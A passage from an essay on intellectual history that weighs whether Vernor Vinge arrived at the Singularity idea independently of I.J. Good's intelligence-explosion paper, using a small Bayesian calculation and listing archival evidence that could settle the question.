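Vinge's statement to Blaschke in 2003 fits well with his having developed the idea independently. After describing the 1982 panel and "Bookworm, Run!", he added, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper", and said that Good did "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". Vinge had quoted the paper ten years earlier, so he can't have meant that he had only just found it. But he presented it as something he came across after developing the idea himself, and he did so again in 2007. He also told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently".

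On this account, Vinge read stories such as Anderson's, wrote one of his own, and couldn't continue it. He named the difficulty in 1982 and published the idea the next year. When he looked for precursors a decade later, he found that Good had already made a similar argument. Some evidence supports every step except how he found the paper.

Early influence could have left almost the same record if Vinge forgot it. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that he reached the idea independently, 25% confident that he learned it from Good and remembered doing so, and 25% confident that he learned it from Good and forgot. The known part of the 1987 note doesn't mention Good. That silence is certain if Vinge never knew about him or had forgotten him, but suppose it had only a 30% chance if he remembered. The three probabilities then become

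| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | 50% | 61% |
| Influence that he remembered | 25% | 9% |
| Influence that he forgot | 25% | 30% |

The note is strong evidence against the possibility that Good influenced Vinge and Vinge remembered it. But it leaves independent invention twice as likely as forgotten influence, as before. More notes and interviews in which Vinge doesn't mention Good wouldn't change that ratio.

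Vinge may also have come up with the Singularity himself, as a limit on prediction. Good's paper may then have given him the clearest explanation of the runaway, in which intelligent machines create still better ones. The 1987 note and the known extract from the *Omni* column are about minds that people can't understand, but neither includes this step. It appears in the 1993 essay, where Vinge writes that progress would involve "still more intelligent entities -- on a still-shorter time scale", a few paragraphs before he quotes Good.

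Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* came out before the date he gave for finding Good's paper. If a character in it explains that superhuman minds would create better ones, then Vinge already had that step of the argument. If the explanation uses Good's definition or the phrase "last invention", the date would be in doubt.

Vinge's private papers could show more about when he first encountered Good's ideas. He told Lightspeed that he wrote ideas down as they occurred to him and kept them in an "idea box". A note from the 1960s about an intelligence explosion that named Good would establish early influence. A manuscript of "Bookworm, Run!" from before 1965 that described runaway growth in intelligence would rule out the 1965 paper as its source, though not Good's 1959 report or the anthology. A photocopy of the paper with a 1992 library stamp would support Vinge's memory of when he found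 it, but he could still have heard the argument from someone else twenty years earlier.
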